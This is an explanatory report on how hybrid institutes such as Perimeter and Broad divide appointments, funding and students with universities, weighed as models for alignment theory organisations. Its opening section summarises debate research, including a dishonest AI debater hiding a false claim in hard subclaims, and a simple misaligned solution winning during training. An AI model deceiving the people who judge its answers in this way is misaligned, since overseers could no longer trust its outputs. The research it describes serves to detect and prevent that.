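# Hybrid university–independent institutes in basic science as models for alignment theory

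## What a hybrid institute is, and what alignment theory is

A hybrid institute is a research institute with its own money and management that depends on universities for some of its people, students or appointments. Several of the best-known centres of basic science fit this description to some degree: the Perimeter Institute in physics, the Broad Institute, Janelia and the Arc Institute in biology, the Santa Fe Institute in complex systems, and the Flatiron Institute in computational science. In 2026 researchers founded organisations for a much younger subject, the theory of AI alignment. They face choices that the older institutes have already made, such as whom to draw from universities, on what terms, and what to pay for themselves.

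### What a university post bundles together

A professor at a research university gets a salary, a title, students and often tenure from one employer, and owes that employer teaching, committee work and research. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), in its leaflet *Tenure*, defines a tenured post as an indefinite appointment that the university can end only for adequate cause or in extraordinary circumstances, such as a financial emergency or the closure of a programme. Tenure exists to protect academic freedom, so that professors can publish unwelcome work without losing their jobs. In the AAUP's survey of tenure practices (2022), the probationary period averaged 5.7 years, with the decisive review at around year six. Many academics hold posts that do not lead to tenure. Colby (2025), in *Tenure and Contingency in US Higher Education, Fall 2023*, distinguishes tenured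 posts, probationary "tenure-track" posts, and full-time posts outside the tenure system.

A university pays its professors' salaries, but most of the money for their research comes from elsewhere. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) treats research as part of the job a professor's university salary already covers. Its grants therefore generally pay no more than two months of that salary a year, according to the NSF rules reproduced in Iowa State University's *Guidelines for Salary of Senior Personnel Charged to NSF Awards* (2023). The rest of a grant goes to students, postdocs (researchers on short contracts after the doctorate), equipment and travel. A professor who wants to keep a group together therefore has to keep winning grants.

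Grants also bring paperwork. Licitra's *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research* cites a survey of more than 11,000 researchers in which the typical US academic spent over 40 percent of federally funded research time on administrative and regulatory matters. The National Academies put the share at 42.3 percent in 2006 and 2012 and 44.3 percent in 2018. These are the researchers' own estimates, and projects outside physics and mathematics carried the heavier load, so a pure theorist probably loses less time than these figures suggest.

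A hybrid institute and a university divide these functions between them. The institute might pay for the research while the university grants tenure, or it might supply the building and the engineers while the university enrols the students. The exact division differs from one institute to the next.

### Seven design questions

Seven questions are enough to describe how any of these institutes works.

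1. Who employs the researcher, and who grants tenure? One person can hold posts at a university and an institute, with duties and often salary divided between them. This is a joint appointment. An institute that grants no tenure of its own may offer term appointments, which last a fixed number of years and continue only after a review.
2. Where does the researcher work? A core researcher leads a group and has the institute as main workplace, whoever the formal employer is. An affiliate stays at a university but has a lasting role at the institute.
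3. Who pays, for how long, and may the researcher take outside grants? Some institutes give their scientists internal funding, which replaces grants they would otherwise have to win elsewhere.
4. Who awards the students' degrees? An institute that cannot award doctorates needs a university partner if it wants doctoral students.
5. Is there a shared technical group, meaning permanent professional staff who build and run tools for many research groups?
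6. How does the institute review people, and how do they leave? Leaving is a much smaller matter for someone who has kept a university chair.
7. Who governs? A donor, a board and a pair of partner universities will want different things, and one of them can usually change the institute's direction or end its funding.

The answers constrain one another. For instance, an institute that relies on term appointments can more easily recruit an established professor if the professor keeps tenure at a university during the appointment.

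### Alignment theory and three of its problems

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of the work on it is experimental. Developers train a model, test it, and fix the failures they find. Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work that seeks reasons, beyond test results, to expect a system to behave well. Resolution, a nonprofit that started in 2026, describes the goal as principled grounds for confidence that good behaviour in training and evaluation will carry over to situations that are harder to control, such as long real-world tasks. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, says that testing is crucial for finding failures but cannot establish that an important class of failures is absent.

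The reasons vary in strength. One of the stronger kinds is an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if training runs long enough on enough data. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not plan to prove one for them. It hopes to prove guarantees that hold under stated assumptions about training, and then to bring real training closer to those assumptions. People judging the field should therefore expect its theorems to depend on such assumptions.

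Debate is a good example. Developers have to grade a model's answers to train it, and some answers are too long or too hard for a person to check. In a debate, one AI gives an answer, a second AI attacks it, and a human judge rules only on the last narrow point in dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. The second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the first AI responds by tracing through the function. The second AI then disputes a single library call, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the installed version differs from the documentation. The judge can check the version number without reading the rest of the code.

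Debate does not automatically reward honesty, because a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that nobody, including the honest opponent, can find the false one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared unprompted in early experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address it by changing the rules. A "prover", Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and an "estimator", Bob, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and asserts that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. Bob does not have to find the flaw, but he does need probabilities that Alice cannot reliably show to be too high or too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can compute them with not much more effort than Alice uses. If Alice has hidden an error that neither of them can find, Bob assigns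 low probabilities and Alice cannot win by challenging them.

The result shows that an honest prover can always win if it has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion holds up under small shifts in the probabilities of its subclaims. It also shows that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover. For some true claims, the only arguments an efficient prover could find are unstable, so the protocol rejects these claims along with the false ones. This makes the protocol less useful, but it errs on the side of safety.

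The proof also leaves a different kind of gap, because it covers only what happens when both debaters play their best strategies. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) expresses the hope that training moves the models towards that point, but whether it does depends on how neural networks learn.

Singular learning theory is one attempt to find out. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers, and many different settings can fit the training data equally well while computing their answers in different ways. On unfamiliar inputs they may then disagree. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over two decades, to the choice between two such solutions. Call them *u*, which is simple but misaligned, and *v*, which is complex and does what the developers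 wanted. In an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all parameter settings and updates it with each example, the odds between the neighbourhoods of *u* and *v* after *n* examples are roughly

$$\log \frac{p(u)}{p(v)} \approx n\,[\ell(v)-\ell(u)] + [\lambda(v)-\lambda(u)]\log n$$

Here ℓ is the loss, or average error on the training data, and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. A solution has a low λ if it sits in a broad basin, where many small changes to the parameters barely alter the loss. The first term favours the better fit and grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the second favours the simpler solution and grows only with the logarithm of that amount.

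Suppose, to use invented numbers, that *v* fits better by 0.001 per example but its λ is higher by 10. Then the misaligned solution has the better odds until the learner has seen about 117,000 examples. If the two fit equally well, the first term is zero and more data never makes *v* the more likely solution, so good training data may not be enough. *Patterning* (2026) gives λ's role in breaking such ties as a reason to care about it.

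However, developers do not train networks this way. They use stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts one setting of the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (November 2026) still listed the restriction to Bayesian learning among the theory's limits. The evidence linking the theory to ordinary training is largely experimental. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), for example, measured values of λ track when a network that has memorised its training data starts to generalise. The paper's exact formulas cover only shallow networks of a special kind.

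A third problem is estimating the probability of failures too rare to turn up in testing, which Wu and Hilton (2024) named low probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a hundred million responses. A tester would need about a hundred million runs to expect to see it once, but a service handling a billion responses a day would produce it about ten times daily. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) puts the range of interest at probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion, where plain sampling is not feasible.

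The alternative is to calculate the probability from the network's weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, do this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic type of neural network, without running any inputs through them. They describe the spread of possible inputs by its mean, its covariances and further statistics called cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. They then use the weights to work out how each layer changes those statistics. They prove that, for networks of fixed depth and when the required accuracy is high enough, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In one test, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the relative error stayed under 30 percent for events with a probability of roughly two in a million.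 Sampling with that much computation would miss such an event about 99 times in 100.

But those networks had random weights and had not been trained. Training puts structure into the weights, and Wu and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to handle that structure. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time, is very different from a random network 256 units wide.

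### What the work consumes

Alignment theory needs researchers' time above all, particularly for deciding which theorems would matter, since AI systems now prove hard ones. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and the debate paper supports this. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because the preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, where the corrected version uses marginal ones. Three co-authors from the University of California, Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the mistake. The other three had done their work at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

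That episode is also an argument for contact with other theorists, inside and outside universities. Another is that the problems depend on each other. For example, a safe outcome of debate is of little use if training never reaches it. Resolution argues that separate groups that trade ideas every six months would get through very few rounds before superintelligence arrives. Resolution has an interest in making this argument, since it is raising money for a large organisation that would house many approaches, but the point about slow exchange does not depend on who makes it. Many mathematicians have no way into the field. The University of Sydney's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, a seminar series in late 2025, aimed to give them one. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute is not affiliated with any university, but it plans to run seminars and working groups like those of a mathematics department,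 according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

Researchers already work on alignment theory both inside and outside universities. *You Are What You Eat* has authors from five universities and two other organisations. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, produced the work on random networks with money from a UK government programme, and one author held an NSF graduate fellowship.

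Computing is a newer expense for theorists, and a budget built around students and travel does not cover it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how Resolution used AI agents to formalise resolution of singularities, a theorem that underlies singular learning theory, in the proof-checking language Lean. The job took about a week, produced some 600,000 lines of Lean and cost an estimated 135,000 dollars in model usage.

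Access to frontier models is harder still to get, because money alone may not buy it. Developers sometimes keep their strongest models from the public for long periods, and Resolution warns that they may be unwilling to share them with independent organisations that have not invested heavily in security. A theorist working alone can prove a theorem about debate without this access, but cannot test whether its assumptions hold for the systems that matter most.

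These needs overlap only partly with those of a biology laboratory or a physics department, so a feature that explains an older institute's success might not help an alignment theorist. Which features made the six institutes productive, and which of those would help alignment theory?

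## Perimeter Institute: physicists shared with the University of Waterloo

Theoretical physicists need much the same things as alignment theorists: time, colleagues and some computing. They rarely need a laboratory, so their work is cheap by the standards of modern science. The Perimeter Institute in Waterloo, Ontario, only researches theoretical physics, teaches it and explains it to the public. Of its 47 senior researchers in 2024/25, 27 worked there full time and 20 were professors at seven Canadian universities who gave it part of their time. The institute calls these professors associate faculty and the arrangement a cross-appointment.

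### One founder and two governments

Mike Lazaridis, who created the BlackBerry phone, founded Perimeter in 1999 as an independent charity, and its researchers started work in 2001. By June 2008 he had given it 150 million dollars (all sums are Canadian), according to Physics Today's *Mike Lazaridis Donates Additional $50 Million to Perimeter Institute* (2008). Ontario pledged 50 million in 2006, the federal government matched it in 2007, and Lazaridis added another 50 million in 2008. He was probably keeping a promise that dated from Ontario's pledge, according to Research Money's *Lazaridis increases commitment to Perimeter*. Private gifts, which the newsletter put at more than 200 million in all, went into an endowment that Perimeter invests to fund its future work.

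From 2007 to 2022, the federal and Ontario governments each paid the institute 10 million dollars a year. According to Perimeter Institute's *Summary of Operating Costs*, the federal government has now committed 34 million over five years, to 2029, and Ontario 36 million over three, to 2027. That is 6.8 million a year from the federal government and 12 million from Ontario, so the federal payment has dropped by about a third even before inflation.

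Perimeter received 13.7 million dollars in government grants and 8.6 million in private gifts and research grants in the eight months to March 2025, a short financial year because it was moving its year-end to match the governments'. It spent 24.9 million over the same period, and its endowment helps to cover the gap. Just over half of the spending went on research, 2.1 million on training students, 3.2 million on outreach, and 6.7 million on administration, buildings, computing and fundraising.

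According to the *Evaluation of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics* (2017), a volunteer board drawn from business and universities has the final say at the institute, and the federal government does not manage it. An advisory committee of international scientists reviews the research and reports to the board. The evaluation is from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that funds Perimeter.

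### How the joint appointment works

In late 2023, the University of Waterloo and Perimeter Institute advertised an assistant professorship to start in July 2024, under the title *Tenure Track Faculty Position in Machine Learning for Mathematical & Quantum Physics*.

The University of Waterloo appoints the successful applicant to a tenure-track position in its Department of Applied Mathematics. Under the university's *Policy 76* (2000), the department chair, the dean and the provost must all approve a new professor, and so must the Board of Governors if the person arrives with tenure. According to the advertisement, the new professor spends 50 percent of their time at Perimeter as an Associate.

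All of a Waterloo professor's other work has to fit into the remaining half. The two institutions wanted someone enthusiastic about teaching undergraduates and graduates and supervising research students, but they didn't specify how many courses that person would teach. The protection from teaching that the Perimeter half provides therefore depends on what the department agrees to.

The post is on Waterloo's tenure track, so Waterloo decides whether to grant tenure. Perimeter reviews its Associates separately. According to Perimeter Institute's *2024/25 Annual Report Supplement*, Associates send the executive director a research report every year, and junior Associates also have a mid-term review. A poor review could presumably end the Associate role without ending the professorship, though the advertisement does not cover that case.

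The advertisement lists a single salary range, 110,000 to 160,000 dollars, with no breakdown of what the university and the institute each pay. They may split the salary evenly, to match the division of time, but that is a guess.

Other universities use the same model. The University of Guelph and Perimeter Institute advertised a post for 2025 that combined a tenure-track job at Guelph with an associate position at Perimeter. In 2024/25, McMaster and Perimeter jointly recruited Wenjie Ji, who works on quantum matter.

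Perimeter argues that the scheme lets universities hire people they could not have attracted alone. The institute has an interest in saying so, but some evidence from the university's side supports the claim. In 2002 Lazaridis set up a second centre, the Institute for Quantum Computing (IQC), inside the University of Waterloo. The federal department surveyed IQC's professors for ISED's *Evaluations of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics* (2021), and half of those who answered gave access to Perimeter as one reason for joining. All of Perimeter's associates in quantum information also held posts at IQC, where experimenters test ideas from Perimeter's theorists.

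A university can also lose shared faculty to the institute. Luis Lehner, who studies gravity, began a joint appointment with the University of Guelph and Perimeter in 2009 and moved to Perimeter full time in 2012, according to Perimeter's faculty biographies.

### Why full-time faculty still need a university

Perimeter hires its 27 full-time researchers itself. Perimeter Institute's *2025-2026 Research Faculty* (2025) confirms that it has its own tenured and tenure-track posts. The advisory committee reviews tenured appointments and promotions. These researchers do little teaching or administration and do not have to write grant applications.

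Physicists who work mainly at Perimeter still need a university, because Perimeter's students get their degrees from one. Robert Myers, a former director, teaches and supervises graduate students as an adjunct professor in Waterloo's physics department. Waterloo's rules put adjuncts in a separate category from regular faculty. His arrangement is the opposite of the Associates', since his main job is at Perimeter and the university post gives him access to students.

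A university post also gives access to public research money. In 2021 ISED found that Discovery Grants were the only funding Perimeter's researchers could apply for from NSERC, the federal agency that funds university science, and that they could apply only through a faculty position at a university. The money went to that university. Researchers could spend it on graduate students but not on postdocs, who made up 60 percent of Perimeter's resident research community in 2019/20. The institute had to pay for most of its postdocs itself.

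Perimeter's researchers won only 2 million dollars in NSERC Discovery Grants from 2015 to 2019, while the federal government gave the institute 10 million every year. Their access to NSERC funding may have widened since then. In 2024/25 Alex May, a full-time faculty member, received 484,500 dollars over two years from a different NSERC programme, for quantum research with the United Kingdom.

### Students and visitors

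Perimeter Scholars International (PSI) is a one-year master's course in theoretical physics. Students take it at Perimeter and earn a degree accredited by Waterloo. Perimeter has separate academic staff who help run its graduate training. They are early-career scientists who spend at least 40 percent of their time teaching, according to Perimeter Institute's *Research positions*. Lecturers from Canadian and foreign universities also teach. The full-time faculty can therefore have good students nearby without teaching most of the course.

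PSI took 25 students in 2024/25, and 445 people have completed it in 15 years. It is also Perimeter's main source of doctoral students, with about two-thirds of those since 2015 having come through it. Of the 116 people who took the course in the four years to 2020, 86 percent went on to a doctorate, and 31 percent of that group stayed at Perimeter.

Resident doctoral students work full time at Perimeter under one of its faculty and receive their degrees from a partner university. Other doctoral students (35 in 2024/25) split their time between Perimeter and their own university.

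In 2024/25, Perimeter took 15 new postdocs from 1,306 applicants. The usual term is three years. Perimeter's postdocs choose their own research, whereas many postdocs in university departments work on a professor's grant.

The table gives the main groups in 2024/25, using counts from the annual report supplement and from Perimeter Institute's *Faculty and Associate Faculty*.

| Group | Number | Tie to a university |
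|---|---|---|
| Research faculty | 27 | Main post at Perimeter; a university post is needed to supervise degrees |
| Associate faculty | 20 | Professors at seven partner universities, shared with Perimeter |
| Affiliates | 101 | Stay at 34 Canadian universities and other organisations, with a standing invitation to visit |
| Resident postdocs | 70 | Mostly Perimeter's own; some joint fellowships |
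| Resident doctoral students | 78 | Degree from a partner university |
| PSI master's students | 25 | Degree accredited by Waterloo |
| Distinguished Visiting Research Chairs | 48 | Keep permanent posts elsewhere; renewable three-year terms at Perimeter |

Perimeter's Affiliates are less closely tied to the institute than its Associates. They can visit at any time to do research but hold no joint appointment. Almost half work outside Ontario, too far away to commute weekly.

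### What the evaluations found

The best numbers on Perimeter's output come from ISED's 2021 evaluation, which reported the share of papers that ranked among the most-cited 1 percent in the world. The global average is 1 percent by definition. The share was 2.2 percent for Canadian physics and space science as a whole and 4.7 percent for Perimeter. Canada ranked first in the world on this measure in 2019 and would have ranked fourth without the papers by Perimeter's researchers.

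That is a large effect for an institute that was then adding 500 to 600 papers a year, but the calculation somewhat overstates it. The associates' papers belong to Waterloo or Guelph as much as to Perimeter, and some of that work would have happened in Canada anyway. The comparison also favours Perimeter because it includes every physics department in the country, while Perimeter recruits people whom leading departments around the world want. A fairer test would follow physicists who turned down Perimeter for a university job of similar standing, but neither federal evaluation attempted this. ISED warned that it is hard to credit Canada's success in these fields to any one organisation.

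Large collaborations complicate the count further. More than 50 institutions took part in the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio dishes around the world that produced the first image of a black hole in 2019. Perimeter's researchers built mathematical models and analysis software for the project, and Avery Broderick, one of the shared professors, helps lead the collaboration.

Perimeter's contribution is easier to isolate at CHIME, a radio telescope in British Columbia. Perimeter's researchers wrote algorithms that made its search for fast radio bursts, very brief signals from outside our galaxy, 100 times faster. By the time of the 2021 evaluation, CHIME had detected more than 1,000 bursts, compared with 79 for all other telescopes combined. The algorithms do not account for all of that lead, since CHIME also gathers far more data than a traditional telescope. Still, the theorists'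 work had a visible effect on an experiment, which citation counts cannot measure.

The testimonials in the evaluations deserve less weight. KPMG, an accounting firm, carried out the 2017 evaluation for ISED and interviewed seven people: three Perimeter managers, two members of its board, and two officials in the branch that handled its funding. For evidence on performance, KPMG relied on its own earlier review, which Perimeter's funding agreement required. The interviewees for that review included eight of the nine members of Perimeter's advisory committee, according to Research Money's *Perimeter Institute's research and social impacts get glowing review in KPMG report*. In the 2017 evaluation, KPMG acknowledged that its interviewees might be biased but called the problem minor, which seems generous. It also found no institute similar enough to Perimeter for a proper comparison of costs.

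There is little evidence on what former postdocs go on to do. Of those who left between 2015 and 2020, 12 percent went into the private sector, in areas such as finance, data analysis and technology start-ups. Most of the others probably stayed in research, but ISED did not break down the remaining 88 percent, so the number who won permanent posts is unknown. Myers has supervised more than 150 postdocs and graduate students, and roughly 50 of them now hold faculty positions. This gives some indication, but it covers his whole career, including his years at McGill University, and he is not a typical supervisor.

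### Money and the choice of fields

Perimeter began with Lazaridis's fortune and still relies on him for money. When an anonymous donor gave 1.5 million dollars over six years for an early-career chair, Lazaridis agreed to match it, according to Perimeter Institute's *Mayuko Yamashita awarded new Hideki Yukawa Chair*. An institute that depends on its founder this way is at risk if he loses interest or money.

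Other donors have followed Lazaridis. Perimeter Institute lists 20 million dollars from Carlo Fidani for a cosmology centre and 10 million for a quantum matter centre named after Clay Riddell. The endowment also gives some protection, since Lazaridis cannot take back what he has given. KPMG found that governments supplied 53.5 percent of Perimeter's funding and private sources 46.5 percent, and that Perimeter raised 2.56 dollars elsewhere for every federal dollar.

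But Perimeter also depends on governments, which supplied about 61 percent of its income from grants and gifts in the eight months to March 2025. The larger of the two agreements, Ontario's, runs out in 2027. Interviewees told ISED in 2021 that government funding reassures private donors because it implies oversight. If they are right, losing a government grant could also cost Perimeter some private gifts.

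Another objection is that Perimeter can put many of its people on quantum gravity, the attempt to reconcile quantum theory with Einstein's account of gravity, where experiments can rarely settle a dispute. A university department has less freedom to do this because it has to cover the physics its students need to learn. Lee Smolin, one of Perimeter's founding faculty, helped start an approach called loop quantum gravity, and several of his colleagues work on string theory, its best-known rival. High citation counts do not resolve the objection, because they reflect what other theorists find interesting, and a whole community can be interested in the wrong idea.

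Perimeter guards against error by supporting a variety of approaches. ISED's 2017 evaluation describes a culture in which researchers pursue orthodox and speculative approaches side by side across nine fields. Some of those fields, such as quantum information and cosmology, stay close to experiment, as the work on CHIME shows. Hiring from rival schools limits the damage if one of them turns out to be mistaken, but not if they all are. In 2021 ISED recommended that it and Perimeter develop measures of the institute's influence on experiments and industry, which suggests that good measures did not yet exist.

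Artificial intelligence is one of Perimeter's newer research areas. In 2018 the institute opened a laboratory that applies machine learning to quantum physics, and companies such as 1QBit, a quantum computing firm, have placed researchers there. The 2023 joint post was in the same area. The University of Waterloo and Perimeter Institute later advertised a second joint post in *Tenure-Track Faculty Position at the Intersection of AI, Theoretical Physics*, starting in July 2026 with a salary of 130,000 to 160,000 dollars.

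The newer post has a more complicated structure. The professor belongs to Waterloo's applied mathematics department and to Perimeter, and also joins a laboratory on the physics of information and AI that Waterloo set up with money from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation. The advertisement also mentions links with an AI campus in Heilbronn, Germany. Unlike the 2023 advertisement, it does not specify how much time the professor spends at Perimeter, which leaves more for the parties to negotiate. Perimeter separately listed its own tenure-track position in AI and theoretical physics for 2026.

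Most of this work uses AI as a tool for physics, but the joint post also covers the mathematical and physical foundations of AI itself. Although the advertisement does not mention safety or alignment, a researcher in singular learning theory would have fitted the description.

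## Broad Institute: a joint venture of Harvard and MIT

Biologists who study whole genomes need far more equipment than theoretical physicists do. The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read all the DNA in a human cell, was complete by 2003. Geneticists wanted to know which differences between people's DNA contribute to disease, which meant comparing many people at a huge number of points along the genome. A professor with one laboratory and a few grants could not buy the machines or hire the programmers this required.

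Eric Lander, an MIT geneticist, had run a large genome centre during the Human Genome Project. He told Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, that academics often think of projects too big for their own laboratories. The chemist Stuart Schreiber also had such a project. He wanted a chemical probe for every protein, but thought no single department had the equipment or expertise to analyse the resulting data. Both became founding members of the Broad Institute (rhymes with "code") in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

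### From joint venture to separate nonprofit

Harvard, its affiliated hospitals, MIT and the Whitehead Institute, a nearby biomedical research institute, announced the plan on 19 June 2003. Los Angeles philanthropists Eli and Edythe Broad pledged US$100 million over ten years. Harvard and MIT each agreed to raise another US$100 million, according to Harvard Magazine's *Genomic Joint Venture*. The new institute also took over Lander's genome centre, so it had experienced staff from the start.

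The founders planned for 12 core researchers, half from Harvard and its hospitals and half from MIT and Whitehead, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Broad Institute created*. MIT handled the administration, but the two universities governed the institute jointly and shared its overhead, The Scientist reported. Lander took a second professorship at Harvard Medical School so that he too belonged equally to both universities.

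Harvard and MIT found it easier to share control of the institute equally than to balance the number of researchers from each university. The first four core researchers all had Harvard posts. Steven Hyman, then Harvard's provost, explained that the institute's subjects attracted researchers at nearby hospitals, which tended to be Harvard affiliates. David Altshuler, one of the four, thought it very important that both universities had an equal say in decisions, but said that nobody was counting numbers.

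The Broads had made two commitments of $100 million each by 2008, when they pledged a further $400 million as an endowment. Their foundation paid the first $100 million of the endowment on 1 July 2009, according to the Broad Foundation's *World’s Leading Genomic Medicine Institute Accepts First $100 Million Installment* (2009). The foundation now puts its total at $700 million, so it must have added about $100 million since the 2008 pledge.

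Broad began as a ten-year experiment inside MIT, but an endowment is supposed to last indefinitely. According to Xconomy's *Broad Institute Will Sever Administrative—Not Research—Ties with MIT and Harvard*, the institute told its staff that permanent status required a separate nonprofit with its own board. That nonprofit started on the day of the first endowment payment. Staff who had worked for Harvard or MIT became the institute's employees, while professors kept their university appointments.

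The even split of 2003 no longer applies to the board. Going by the titles in Broad Institute's *Board of Directors*, three of the 16 members come from Harvard and its hospitals and two from MIT. Half are current or former investors and company executives, and the president of the Broad Foundation is a vice-chair. But the founding partners can still veto large withdrawals from the endowment. If the payout formula gives more than 6 percent of the endowment's value the year before, the institute must reduce the payout unless Harvard, MIT and the Broad Foundation all agree, according to Broad Institute's *Independent Auditors’ Reports* for the year to June 2025.

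### Core researchers and affiliates

Broad has 23 core researchers and more than 350 associate members, according to MIT's catalogue. The core researchers have their main laboratory at the institute but remain professors at MIT, Harvard or a Harvard-affiliated hospital. Broad Institute's *Institutional leadership* describes them as full citizens of those home institutions, with full teaching and other duties. By contrast, the joint post that Perimeter advertised in 2023 reserved half of the professor's time for the institute. Broad mainly offers professors space, colleagues and technical staff, and they still have to find time for their work there. Graduate students can do all their research at Broad, but they earn their degrees from their home institutions.

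Associate members keep their main laboratory elsewhere but have principal investigator status at Broad, so they can start and lead projects there, with funding, laboratory members or space on its campus. Affiliate faculty, a looser category, are professors who advise and collaborate. According to the Broad Institute's *Broadies*, tenured and tenure-track professors at the partner institutions can nominate themselves for either role.

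In 2003 the founders expected 12 core researchers and at least 30 associates, according to MIT News. The core has roughly doubled since then, while the number of associates is more than eleven times that minimum. Broad therefore grew mostly by adding professors who already had a laboratory and a salary elsewhere. This is much cheaper than building laboratories for 350 people, and no one has to leave their department.

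### Platforms and the people who run them

Broad calls its shared technical groups platforms. In March 2025 it had nine, in areas such as data science, proteomics (the large-scale study of proteins) and genetic perturbation (altering genes to observe the effects). *Broad Institute leadership foresees reductions in non-personnel costs, facilities expenses, and salary* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, describes them. The data science platform had about 300 software engineers and computational biologists in late 2024, according to The Tech's *The Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard lays off 87 employees* (2024).

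Associate status lets a professor lead a project with Broad's resources, but somebody still has to pay for the platform's work. Stacey Gabriel, who oversees the platforms, told staff in 2025 that research grants cover platform costs as well as salaries. A professor planning a large study presumably has to include the platform's work in the grant budget. Customers can also buy services directly, and Broad invoices them when the work is complete. Fees and services brought in $62.8 million in the year to June 2025, up from $49.4 million the year before.

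The platforms also provide a career for scientists who do not want to be professors. According to Broad Institute's *Institute Scientists*, Broad has more than 650 professional scientists, including laboratory biologists, computational scientists and software engineers. They lead projects as well as carrying them out. A selected group serves four-year terms as Institute Scientists, who help set research priorities and recruit and mentor younger colleagues.

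Hyman later moved to Broad to direct its centre for psychiatric research. In 2017 he argued in *Nature* that biology can advance rapidly only if universities create posts of this kind, according to Rutgers University's *Staff Scientist* (2017). He was not neutral, since his institute depends on people in such posts, but he had also seen the alternative as a university provost.

These posts don't come with tenure. The Scientist reported that Broad cut 24 genomics jobs in 2009 and blamed a change in technology, not the recession. In October 2024 it laid off 87 people, 75 of them in data science and IT, when a partnership with Microsoft ended. The partners had built Terra, an online system for analysing biomedical data. A tenured professor can change subject, but an engineer who specialises in one tool can lose the job when the tool goes out of date or its sponsor leaves.

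### One project: the HapMap

The HapMap, one of Broad's early projects, began before the institute existed. Human DNA varies between people at millions of points, and in 2002 checking all of them in thousands of patients was far too expensive. But geneticists had noticed that people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, in blocks. Someone who knew where the blocks were could test a few markers in each and infer most of the rest.

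Lander's genome centre joined an international consortium that proposed to map the blocks. The consortium obtained DNA from people of African, Asian and European ancestry. Centres in several countries divided the genome between them, tested the same samples and put the results in a public database.

The first full map, published in 2005, covered more than a million points in each of 269 people, which is at least 269 million measurements. A laboratory making a thousand a day would have needed more than 700 years, as well as people to write the software, check for errors and work out the statistics of the blocks. Other researchers then used the map to choose markers for studies comparing patients with healthy people, and those studies linked many regions of the genome to common diseases.

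No single laboratory could have produced the HapMap, and Broad was only one of several centres that worked on it. The project is therefore better evidence for large teams with professional staff than for Broad's division of labour with Harvard and MIT. Long-term funding also matters. Lander said in 2008 that projects like this one take several years to yield results, and that an endowment would let scientists work on problems that take ten years or more.

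### What Broad has produced

In *The year ahead*, Todd Golub, the institute's director and another of its first four core researchers, credits Broad's first two decades with three main results: the discovery of genetic variants associated with disease, advances in studying single cells, and gene-editing technologies. All three are major developments in biology, and scientists elsewhere contributed heavily to each. Broad and the University of California have spent years disputing patents on CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing tool.

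The available figures measure the institute's size better than its quality. By the time it was 15 years old, its 4,300 members had published thousands of scientific papers, according to The Harvard Crimson. Like Perimeter's citation figures, that total includes work that shared professors would have done anyway. Revenue rose from $430.5 million in 2017 to $828 million in the year to June 2025. The 2025 figure includes $32.9 million from licences and royalties on the institute's inventions, which at least shows that companies find some of them worth paying for.

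The founders declared the experiment a success after about four years, but they had funded and run it themselves, and many of its larger projects had not had time to finish.

### Dependence on federal grants

Grants and contracts supplied 459 million dollars of Broad's revenue in the year to June 2025. The federal government provided 55 percent of that, or about 253 million, down from about 285 million the year before. Nearly all of the federal money came through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

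A cut to one programme can shrink a whole platform. The budget of All of Us, an NIH research programme, fell by 71 percent between 2023 and 2025, a decline that started before the Trump administration took office. Gabriel said the cut had significantly reduced the genomics platform's staff and capabilities.

In 2025 the NIH proposed to cap overhead payments, which cover buildings and administration, at 15 percent. Broad's rate was 75 percent. On a grant with $100,000 of direct research costs, its overhead payment would fall from roughly $75,000 to $15,000. Golub estimated the total loss at $50 million a year.

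Broad laid off 75 people that June, just under 4 percent of its workforce. Of these, 53 had administrative jobs and 22 worked in data science or drug development, according to The Tech's *The Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard lays off 75 employees* (2025). The institute also limited or froze pay rises and cut events, food and parking subsidies. It saved about $42 million altogether, around 5 percent of its annual budget. Golub later called the cuts a direct response to the changing federal climate.

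It may seem odd that an institute with an endowment of 1.38 billion dollars had to do this. However, the endowment paid out only 47 million that year, about 6 percent of what Broad spent. The normal payout follows a formula:

$$D_t = 0.7\,(1+i)\,D_{t-1} + 0.3 \times 0.047\,E_{t-2}$$

Here *D* is the payout, *i* is inflation and *E* is the value of the endowment. Most of each year's payout repeats the previous year's, so a fall in the stock market has a small and delayed effect. But the payout also cannot rise quickly when grants disappear. Even at the 6 percent limit, the endowment would have supplied about 23 million dollars more in 2025, less than half of the loss Golub feared from the cap.

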